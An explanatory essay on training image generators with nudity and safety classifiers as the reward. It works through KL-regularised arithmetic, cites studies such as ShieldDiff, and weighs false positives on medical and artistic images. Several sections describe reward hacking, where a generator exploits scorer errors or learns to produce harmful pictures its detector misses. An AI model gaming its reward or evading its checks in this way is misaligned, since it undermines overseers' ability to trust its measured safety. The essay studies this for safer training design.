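Harmful pictures that a platform misses are harder to count, because they are rare among the pictures it leaves up. If one in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers would also pass many of the non-consensual edits in such a sample, because they could not tell that the person shown had never agreed.

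## What happens when a safety label becomes a training reward

A developer who trains an image generator with a nudity classifier like Instagram's as the reward builds the classifier's mistakes into the generator. This changes the images it produces for all users, by an amount that depends on the details of the training.

### Sampling, scoring and updating

The training of Han and Li, who used prompts such as "naked", repeats a short cycle:

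1. The generator makes a batch of pictures, 32 in this case. It starts each one from random noise and removes the noise in 50 steps. Chance plays a part, so one prompt leads to many different pictures.
2. A program scores each finished picture, and the score becomes the reward.
3. The training program adjusts the generator so that the steps behind high-scoring pictures become more likely. It limits the size of each update.

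The changed generator then produces the next batch. Many methods add a fourth element, a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from the original model, to preserve its ability to produce other kinds of pictures. Han and Li's stated objective has no such penalty. They relied on their second reward, for matching a harmless caption, to keep the pictures sensible.

### What ideal training would produce

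For one prompt, let π₀(x) be the probability that the original generator makes picture x, π(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the reward. With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the KL divergence, is zero if the generator hasn't changed and grows as it changes more. A larger β increases the penalty for changing.

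*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative for each picture to zero:

$$r(x) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(x) gives

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

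where Z is whatever number makes the total 1. Each picture keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a "safe" label and 0 for "unsafe", and β is 0.2. The factor for a safe label is then e⁵, or about 148, and the factor for an unsafe label is 1. The odds of a safe label rise 148-fold, whether or not the labels are right. Two invented prompts show what this does to a classifier's mistakes:

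| Prompt and type of picture | Label | Share before training | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical prompt: harmless medical pictures | Unsafe (wrong) | 90% | 5.7% |
| Medical prompt: other harmless pictures | Safe | 10% | 94.3% |
| Mixed prompt: harmless pictures | Safe | 80% | 94.0% |
| Mixed prompt: harmful pictures | Unsafe | 15% | 0.1% |
| Mixed prompt: harmful pictures the classifier misses | Safe (wrong) | 5% | 5.9% |

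For the medical prompt, the calculation is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 148), or about 6%, so someone who asks for a self-examination photograph will nearly always get something else, such as a clothed patient. A filter with the same fault would also fail these users by refusing most of their requests, but they would know something had gone wrong.

For the mixed prompt, training cuts harmful pictures from 20% of the output to about 6%. Almost all the remaining harmful pictures are ones the classifier misses. These missed pictures now make up a slightly larger share of the output than before training, because they receive the same reward as harmless pictures.

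A filter that discards the original generator's flagged pictures and tries again would produce nearly the same result, since 5/(80 + 5) is also 5.9%. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, as β approaches zero, the ideal generator's output approaches that of the filter, which removes flagged pictures and keeps everything else in its original proportions.

The equivalence fails if the filter simply refuses, and the difference can be large. Suppose that for a prompt requesting explicit pictures, 98% of the output is harmful and flagged, 1% is harmful and missed, and 1% is harmless. With a filter that refuses, 1% of requests produce a harmful picture. After ideal training at β = 0.2, about 38% produce a harmful picture that the classifier misses, and adding the same classifier as a filter wouldn't stop any of them. The rate rises because training replaces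 refusals with pictures that pass, half of which are harmful for this prompt.

The same β can also produce very different shares of safe labels for different prompts. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% safe labels takes a β of about 0.23 if the original generator gets them 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it gets them half the time. Dymetman therefore recommends thinking in terms of the target share of safe labels, though content labeled safe may still be harmful.

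### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula adjusts every picture separately, which no real generator can do. An update that makes one picture less likely also affects pictures that resemble it, and sometimes this reduces other harmful content. Kumar and colleagues trained mainly on nudity, but the share of pictures from violent prompts flagged by Q16, a separate classifier that detects inappropriate content more broadly, also fell from 46.3% to 17.3%. Training might likewise remove many of the harmful pictures that the rewarded classifier misses, so the 38% above illustrates a risk in the arithmetic but doesn't predict what would happen in a real generator.

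Shared weights can also reduce variety. Without a penalty, a generator that repeats one safe picture forever earns the same reward as one that draws every safe picture. With a penalty, the ideal generator keeps its variety, but a real one may be unable to reach the ideal. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy language model that writes sequences of three symbols. Nine of the 27 possible sequences earn the reward because their first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't reliably make the ends match. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The ideal model would have put about half the probability on the other six rewarded sequences.

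No image generator is that limited, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a likely tendency but doesn't prove that it must happen. The equivalent in an image generator would be producing the same few stock pictures of clothed people for every doubtful prompt.

A generator can also learn to exploit the scoring program's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on several common rewards for picture quality. A reward for human preference led to over-saturated colours, and rewards for containing the right objects led to bare scenes. Under every reward they tried, some pictures scored well despite duplicated limbs, warped objects or merged bodies.

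The scoring programs then rated 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had such defects and one that did not. The human-preference scorer gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, where chance would give 50%. The score therefore gave a generator trained on it almost no signal to avoid the defects.

These were rewards for quality, so the study doesn't show how often the same thing happens with safety classifiers. But safety classifiers also miss some harmful images, and Han and Lee measured a small effect of this kind. Their training used a fast program that imitated two full safety detectors. The program missed 4% of what the detectors would have flagged in pictures from the original generator, 6% in pictures from the trained system, and 17% when the researchers deliberately attacked the whole system. These percentages are based on treating the full detectors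 as correct, so they leave out any mistakes the detectors make.

Researchers disagree about how much the distance penalty helps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that it mostly slows reward exploitation. Once penalised and unpenalised generators reached similar rewards, their pictures had similar faults. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a penalty that adapted during training reduced exploitation while rewards stayed high. The two results are compatible if a fixed penalty works less well than an adaptive one, but both concern picture quality rather than safety.

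It also matters what the penalty measures distance from. Kumar and colleagues describe theirs as a guard against straying too far from the previous iteration. If the reference point moves with the generator, ideal training multiplies the odds again in every round, and after n rounds the factor is

$$e^{n/\beta}$$

With β = 0.5, that is about 7 after one round and 22,000 after five. A penalty like this keeps the change in each round small but doesn't limit the total change over many rounds.

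### When every picture gets the same label

Kumar and colleagues use a group-based method, which compares the pictures made from one prompt with each other. If picture i in a group has reward r_i, its influence on the update is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all the pictures get the same label, every r_i equals r̄ and every A_i is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that ordinary training charts don't reveal this, because the accuracy and loss curves look stable.

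*EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a language model trained on mathematics with groups of eight answers. In 58.77% of 16,882 training steps, the rewards within a group were all the same, and this share rose as training went on.

If the classifier flags 99.9% of the pictures generated for a prompt, there is a 98% chance that it will flag all 16 pictures in a group. They then all receive the same reward, so the generator learns almost nothing from the prompts on which it does worst. This also accidentally gives harmless material some protection. If the classifier flags every medical picture, the generator learns nothing from the medical prompt, and its output for that prompt changes only through what it learns from other prompts. Kumar and colleagues use a similarity score that varies from picture to picture as their reward, so this problem mainly concerns developers who use a strict binary label.

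A rare mistake, by contrast, can have too much influence. Suppose the classifier passes 15 of 16 harmless pictures and wrongly flags the other. The formula gives the flagged picture an influence of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26, so the wrong label counts fifteen times as much as each correct one.

### Using the score instead of the label

A developer can avoid the threshold by using the classifier's raw score in the reward. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) does this in a system that rewrites prompts. The system's reward is one minus the Q16 harm score, plus a term for how well the picture matches the original request.

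A raw score penalizes doubtful pictures less than a binary reward does. Suppose the classifier gives the medical pictures a safety score of 0.4 and pictures of clothed patients 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the binary reward cuts the medical share from 90% to 5.7%, as before. The raw score favors the pictures of clothed patients by a factor of e^(0.55/0.2), or about 16, so the medical share falls to 37%, which is still a large drop.

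Using the raw score as a reward also favors some safe pictures over others, which a binary label doesn't do. Two pictures with scores of 0.8 and 0.99 would both count as safe, so a binary reward would leave their relative proportions unchanged. The raw score multiplies the second picture's probability relative to the first by 2.6. Training keeps pushing towards the pictures the classifier scores highest, even when any reasonable person would already consider the lower-scoring ones safe. Dymetman notes that in the extreme case, with no distance penalty and a single top-scoring output, the best strategy is to produce that output every time.

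### Three generators trained for safety

Three studies trained the same open image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, to stop making sexual pictures. The earliest is *ShieldDiff* (Han, Mohamed and Li, 2024). All three report FID, which measures how much generated pictures of everyday scenes differ statistically from real photographs, so lower is better.

| Study | What the safety part of the reward measures | Detector in the nudity test | Safety result | FID before and after |
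| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Han and colleagues | NudeNet's scores for exposed body parts | NudeNet | No nudity detected in 97.8% of pictures | 19.6 → 24.6 |
| Han and Li | "Neutral" and "porn" scores from a different classifier | NudeNet | Detected body parts fell from 810 to 38 | 19.6 → 26.7 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Similarity to a text description shifted towards safety | NudeNet | Detected body parts fell from 646 to 31 | 37.4 → 52.3 |

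None of these rewards is a strict binary label, so the studies are indirect evidence about binary labels. Their results also can't be ranked against each other, because their baseline counts differ. Han and Li counted 810 body parts in images from the untrained generator, while Kumar and colleagues counted 646 using the same 4,703 prompts and the same detector setting.

All three methods clearly reduce nudity, but they also make ordinary pictures look less like real photographs. Kumar and colleagues attribute much of their FID increase to training on generated pictures. Other measures of quality either stayed about the same or improved. Their generator's score on a standard test of following complicated instructions rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, although their training prompts included more than 7,000 of a similar kind.

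The detector's body-part counts also include feet, bellies and armpits, which made up 375 of the 810 detections before Han and Li's training. Only 28 of these remained afterwards. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because removing nude figures also removes their bare feet and bellies. But a generator that draws far fewer bare bellies may also be drawing fewer people at the beach. Both changes lower the count and both are scored as progress, so the count can't be used to tell them apart.

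A test that Han and Li present as a success is a more direct sign that harmless material was lost. They gave the generator prompts that hint at nudity without mentioning it, ten of which were just artists' names, including Gustav Klimt and Anders Zorn. Training raised the share of the resulting pictures with no detected nudity from 66.1% to 100%. Han and colleagues likewise count it as an achievement that their generator avoids nudity in paintings and sculptures. That is a success under a family-safe rulebook, but under the creative community's rulebook, which allows nudity in art, many of the pictures the generator learned to avoid would be false positives.

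FID doesn't reveal this kind of loss because it is computed on images of everyday scenes, in which hardly anyone is nude. Neither FID nor a nudity count measures how often the trained generator still draws a correct self-examination picture, which a hospital would want to know.

### How much the safety reward contributed

Han and Li also tried each half of their reward alone. After 50 rounds with only the safety classifier, 96.1% of pictures from sexual prompts contained no detected nudity, but the pictures matched their prompts less well than at the start. With only the caption reward, the figure was 93.9%, and the match to the prompt held steady. The figure for the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, without any safety training, was 78.3%.

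Much of the improvement may therefore come from rewarding pictures that match "a photo of person wearing cloth" rather than from the safety classifier. Rewarding a match to a fixed description like this removes nudity without classifying any picture as safe or unsafe.

Kumar and colleagues found that only penalizing unsafe content can ruin the images. One version of their method used the negative of an image's similarity to unsafe text as the reward. The detector's average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 91 to 167, and the generator drifted towards shapeless images that matched no text. Their full method lowered the unsafe score further, to 0.002, with an FID of 99.

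One experiment used something close to a binary label. A general vision model classified each picture as matching a forbidden description or not, and each match incurred a fixed 5-point penalty. Adding this penalty to another reward reduced the unsafe score somewhat, from 0.246 to 0.151, but slightly worsened image quality, raising FID from 99.6 to 103.4. This is one comparison on one generator.

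The paper's abstract combines the best safety figures from two versions. The version trained most aggressively against nudity learned only from descriptions of unsafe content. It had 15 detected body parts, but Q16 still flagged 33.4% of its pictures across seven kinds of harm. The other version lowered that figure to 18.1% but had 31 detected body parts.

### Marking the generator with its own teacher

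If NudeNet both supplies the reward and grades the result, a high grade may mean that the generator has stopped drawing nudes or that it has learned to draw nudes NudeNet misses. The 97.8% that Han and colleagues report has this weakness. They partly addressed it with a separate test, in which a program searched for prompts that would defeat the training. NudeNet flagged 3.3% of the resulting pictures, and the researchers found that all of these were false alarms. But they checked only the flagged pictures, and any nudes the detector missed would be among the other 96.7%.

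The two later studies are stronger on this point because the detector used to test the generator was not part of the reward. Han and Lee recognised the same risk in their own work, so they repeated their evaluation with Q16.

A different detector isn't an independent judge of harm. NudeNet and the classifier that Han and Li used as a reward may have learned from similar pictures and miss similar things, and both label an exposed breast as nudity even in a medical guide. If both find less nudity, the generator is producing less of what detectors recognise as nudity. To find out what else it has lost, people would have to judge a random sample of its pictures under stated rules, including pictures from medical and artistic prompts.

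### Why a wrong label does more damage in training

A filter runs when someone requests a picture on a particular service, so it can take the audience into account. A hospital and a children's game can use the same generator with different filters. During training, the developer has the picture and the prompt but doesn't know where the picture will appear or who will see it. To set the reward, the developer has to make one decision, for every future use, about whether the picture is harmful, and that decision shapes what the generator produces on every service.

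Filters are also easier to correct than generators trained on the label. When the BBFC relaxed its rule on cannabis in 2024, an operator with a filter could have raised one threshold the same day. An operator whose generator had learned to avoid cannabis would have to retrain and retest it. The retraining may take little computing. Han and Li's training took about 12 hours of processor time on an old and fairly small generator, but a leading company's model is far larger, and its safety tests require people as well as machines.

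Keeping the safety changes separate from the original model can soften this problem. Han and Li left the original weights alone and trained a small set of added ones, which can be loaded or removed and which also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training. Han and Lee's steering program is also separate from the generator. A company could keep one add-on for each rulebook and return to the original model if a rule changed. This works for companies that run their own generator, but a publisher can't swap anything in a trained model that people have already downloaded.

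Direct access is also the main reason to prefer a reward to a filter, but in the ShieldDiff experiments, training with the reward worked better than the filter even when the filter was on. With Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, 82.1% of results had no detected nudity on one set of sexual prompts, and 57.9% had none on prompts from real users. For the trained generator, the figures were 97.8% and 97.6%. NudeNet graded both methods but had also supplied the reward for the trained generator, so the true gap is probably smaller. That overlap alone is unlikely to explain the roughly 40-point gap on real users' prompts.

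### More scores, or a rulebook the generator can read

One obvious fix is to reward several things at once, which helps when the scoring programs make different mistakes. With the earlier mixed prompt, the classifier misses a quarter of the harmful pictures. If a second classifier also misses a quarter, independently of the first, and the reward requires both to label a picture safe, only 1.25% of the original output is harmful and missed. After ideal training, that share is about 1.5%, compared with 5.9% using one classifier. If both classifiers miss the same pictures, the second doesn't reduce the share at all. In either case, false positives add up because a harmless picture now has to pass both classifiers.

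In the study by Hong and colleagues, combining a preference reward with an object detector made training steadier but did not remove the garish colours and warped objects. A scorer aimed at the specific fault worked better. Using about 200 example pictures, they wrote instructions for a vision model to look for defects, and it picked the clean picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to the preference reward raised the generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, while its beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. A new safety score should likewise target a fault that existing scores are known to miss. A second general nudity detector is unlikely to protect the medical pictures, but a program that recognises clinical illustrations might.

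Separate scores still have to be combined into a single number before they can be used to update the model, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give nudity relative to violence. Han and Li found that doubling the weight on the "porn" score raised the share of nudity-free pictures from 82.9% to 98.0%. They acknowledge that fixed weights can treat mildly unsafe prompts too harshly and very unsafe ones too leniently.

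A judge that takes a rulebook as input, like SafeGuard-VL, could give different rewards for different services, but the generator needs the rulebook as input too. Suppose half the training uses the medical rulebook, under which the medical pictures are safe, and half uses the family-safe one, under which they are unsafe. Without the rulebook in the generator's input, the medical pictures get an average reward of 0.5, and ideal training leaves them at 42% of the output for every service, which is too few for the hospital and far too many for the children's game. With it, they stay at 90% of the hospital's output and make up 5.7% of the game's.

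This is the only remedy that gives both customers roughly what they need from one generator. It requires a judge that can reliably switch between rulebooks, and SafeGuard-VL gained only about a point on the benchmark that tests this. The generator must also treat the rulebook as an instruction that users can't overwrite. Otherwise, anyone could get the pictures by falsely claiming to be a hospital.

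### Votes and doubt

The reward could also be the share of raters who call a picture safe. If 40% of raters object to a picture, a majority label gives it a reward of 1, the same as a picture nobody objects to. The share gives it 0.6, and at β = 0.2 ideal training then cuts its probability relative to an undisputed picture by a factor of about seven.

This still works when raters give binary votes. If the training program picks one rater at random for each picture and uses that person's yes or no as the reward, the average reward is still 0.6, so the ideal result is the same. However, random votes make training noisier, and the group-based formula would distort them because it divides by the spread within each group.

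A vote share, like any average, hides differences in the context each rater imagined. A reward of 0.6 would suit a picture that makes everyone slightly uneasy, but it suits the self-examination photograph badly, because the raters who object may be imagining a children's game and those who approve may be imagining a clinic.

Training has no neutral reward for pictures on which the classifier abstains, because the effect of a picture's reward depends on the rewards of other pictures for the same prompt. If the classifier abstains on all the medical pictures and the developer gives them 0.5, their share falls from 90% to 42%, because the pictures of clothed patients earn 1. Abstentions would also have to earn 1 to leave the share unchanged, but then any harmful picture on which the classifier abstains would earn 1 too. If the classifier abstained on 10 of the 15 harmful pictures it would otherwise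 flag in every hundred from the mixed prompt, the harmful share after training would settle near 16% instead of 6%.

*GARDO* (2025) adjusts the distance penalty according to a measure of uncertainty, instead of choosing a number for doubt. The generator can move freely where uncertainty is low but stays near the original model elsewhere. This is meant to prevent reward hacking without slowing useful learning. Applied to safety, the same method would leave doubtful pictures about as common as they were in the original model, which is reasonable for medical illustrations but much less so for a generator that was producing a lot of borderline abuse.

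### Training on the clear cases and filtering the rest

The remaining option is for the reward to cover only material that nearly every rulebook forbids, such as sexual images of children, and for each service to handle contested pictures with its own filter. In the medical example, the self-examination photograph would receive the full reward and keep its 90% share. The hospital's filter would then allow it and the game's filter would block it. If a service changed its rules for contested material, it would have to adjust its filter but not retrain the generator. By this arithmetic, the arrangement does better than any other that doesn't require the generator to understand rulebooks.

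Limiting the reward to clear cases is hard. The classifier has to detect contested pictures and leave their reward unchanged. Removing such pictures from its training data isn't enough, because the generator will still produce them during its own training and the classifier will still score them. Somebody also has to decide which cases are clear, and the generator will learn from any mistakes in that decision, as it would from any others.

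The effects of training may also spread beyond the cases it targets. Han and Li used only four blunt words for nudity, but the training also affected pictures in the style of Klimt. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar spread, from nudity to violence, as a benefit. A developer who trains only against the worst material would therefore have to check how the training affected similar images. For instance, they could generate self-examination pictures before and after training and ask clinicians to compare them.

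The division of work also suits some developers better than others. A company that offers its generator only on its own website controls the filter, so it can leave contested material to the filter with little risk. A developer who publishes the weights has to expect that many users will remove the filter and be able to generate whatever the training left in the model.
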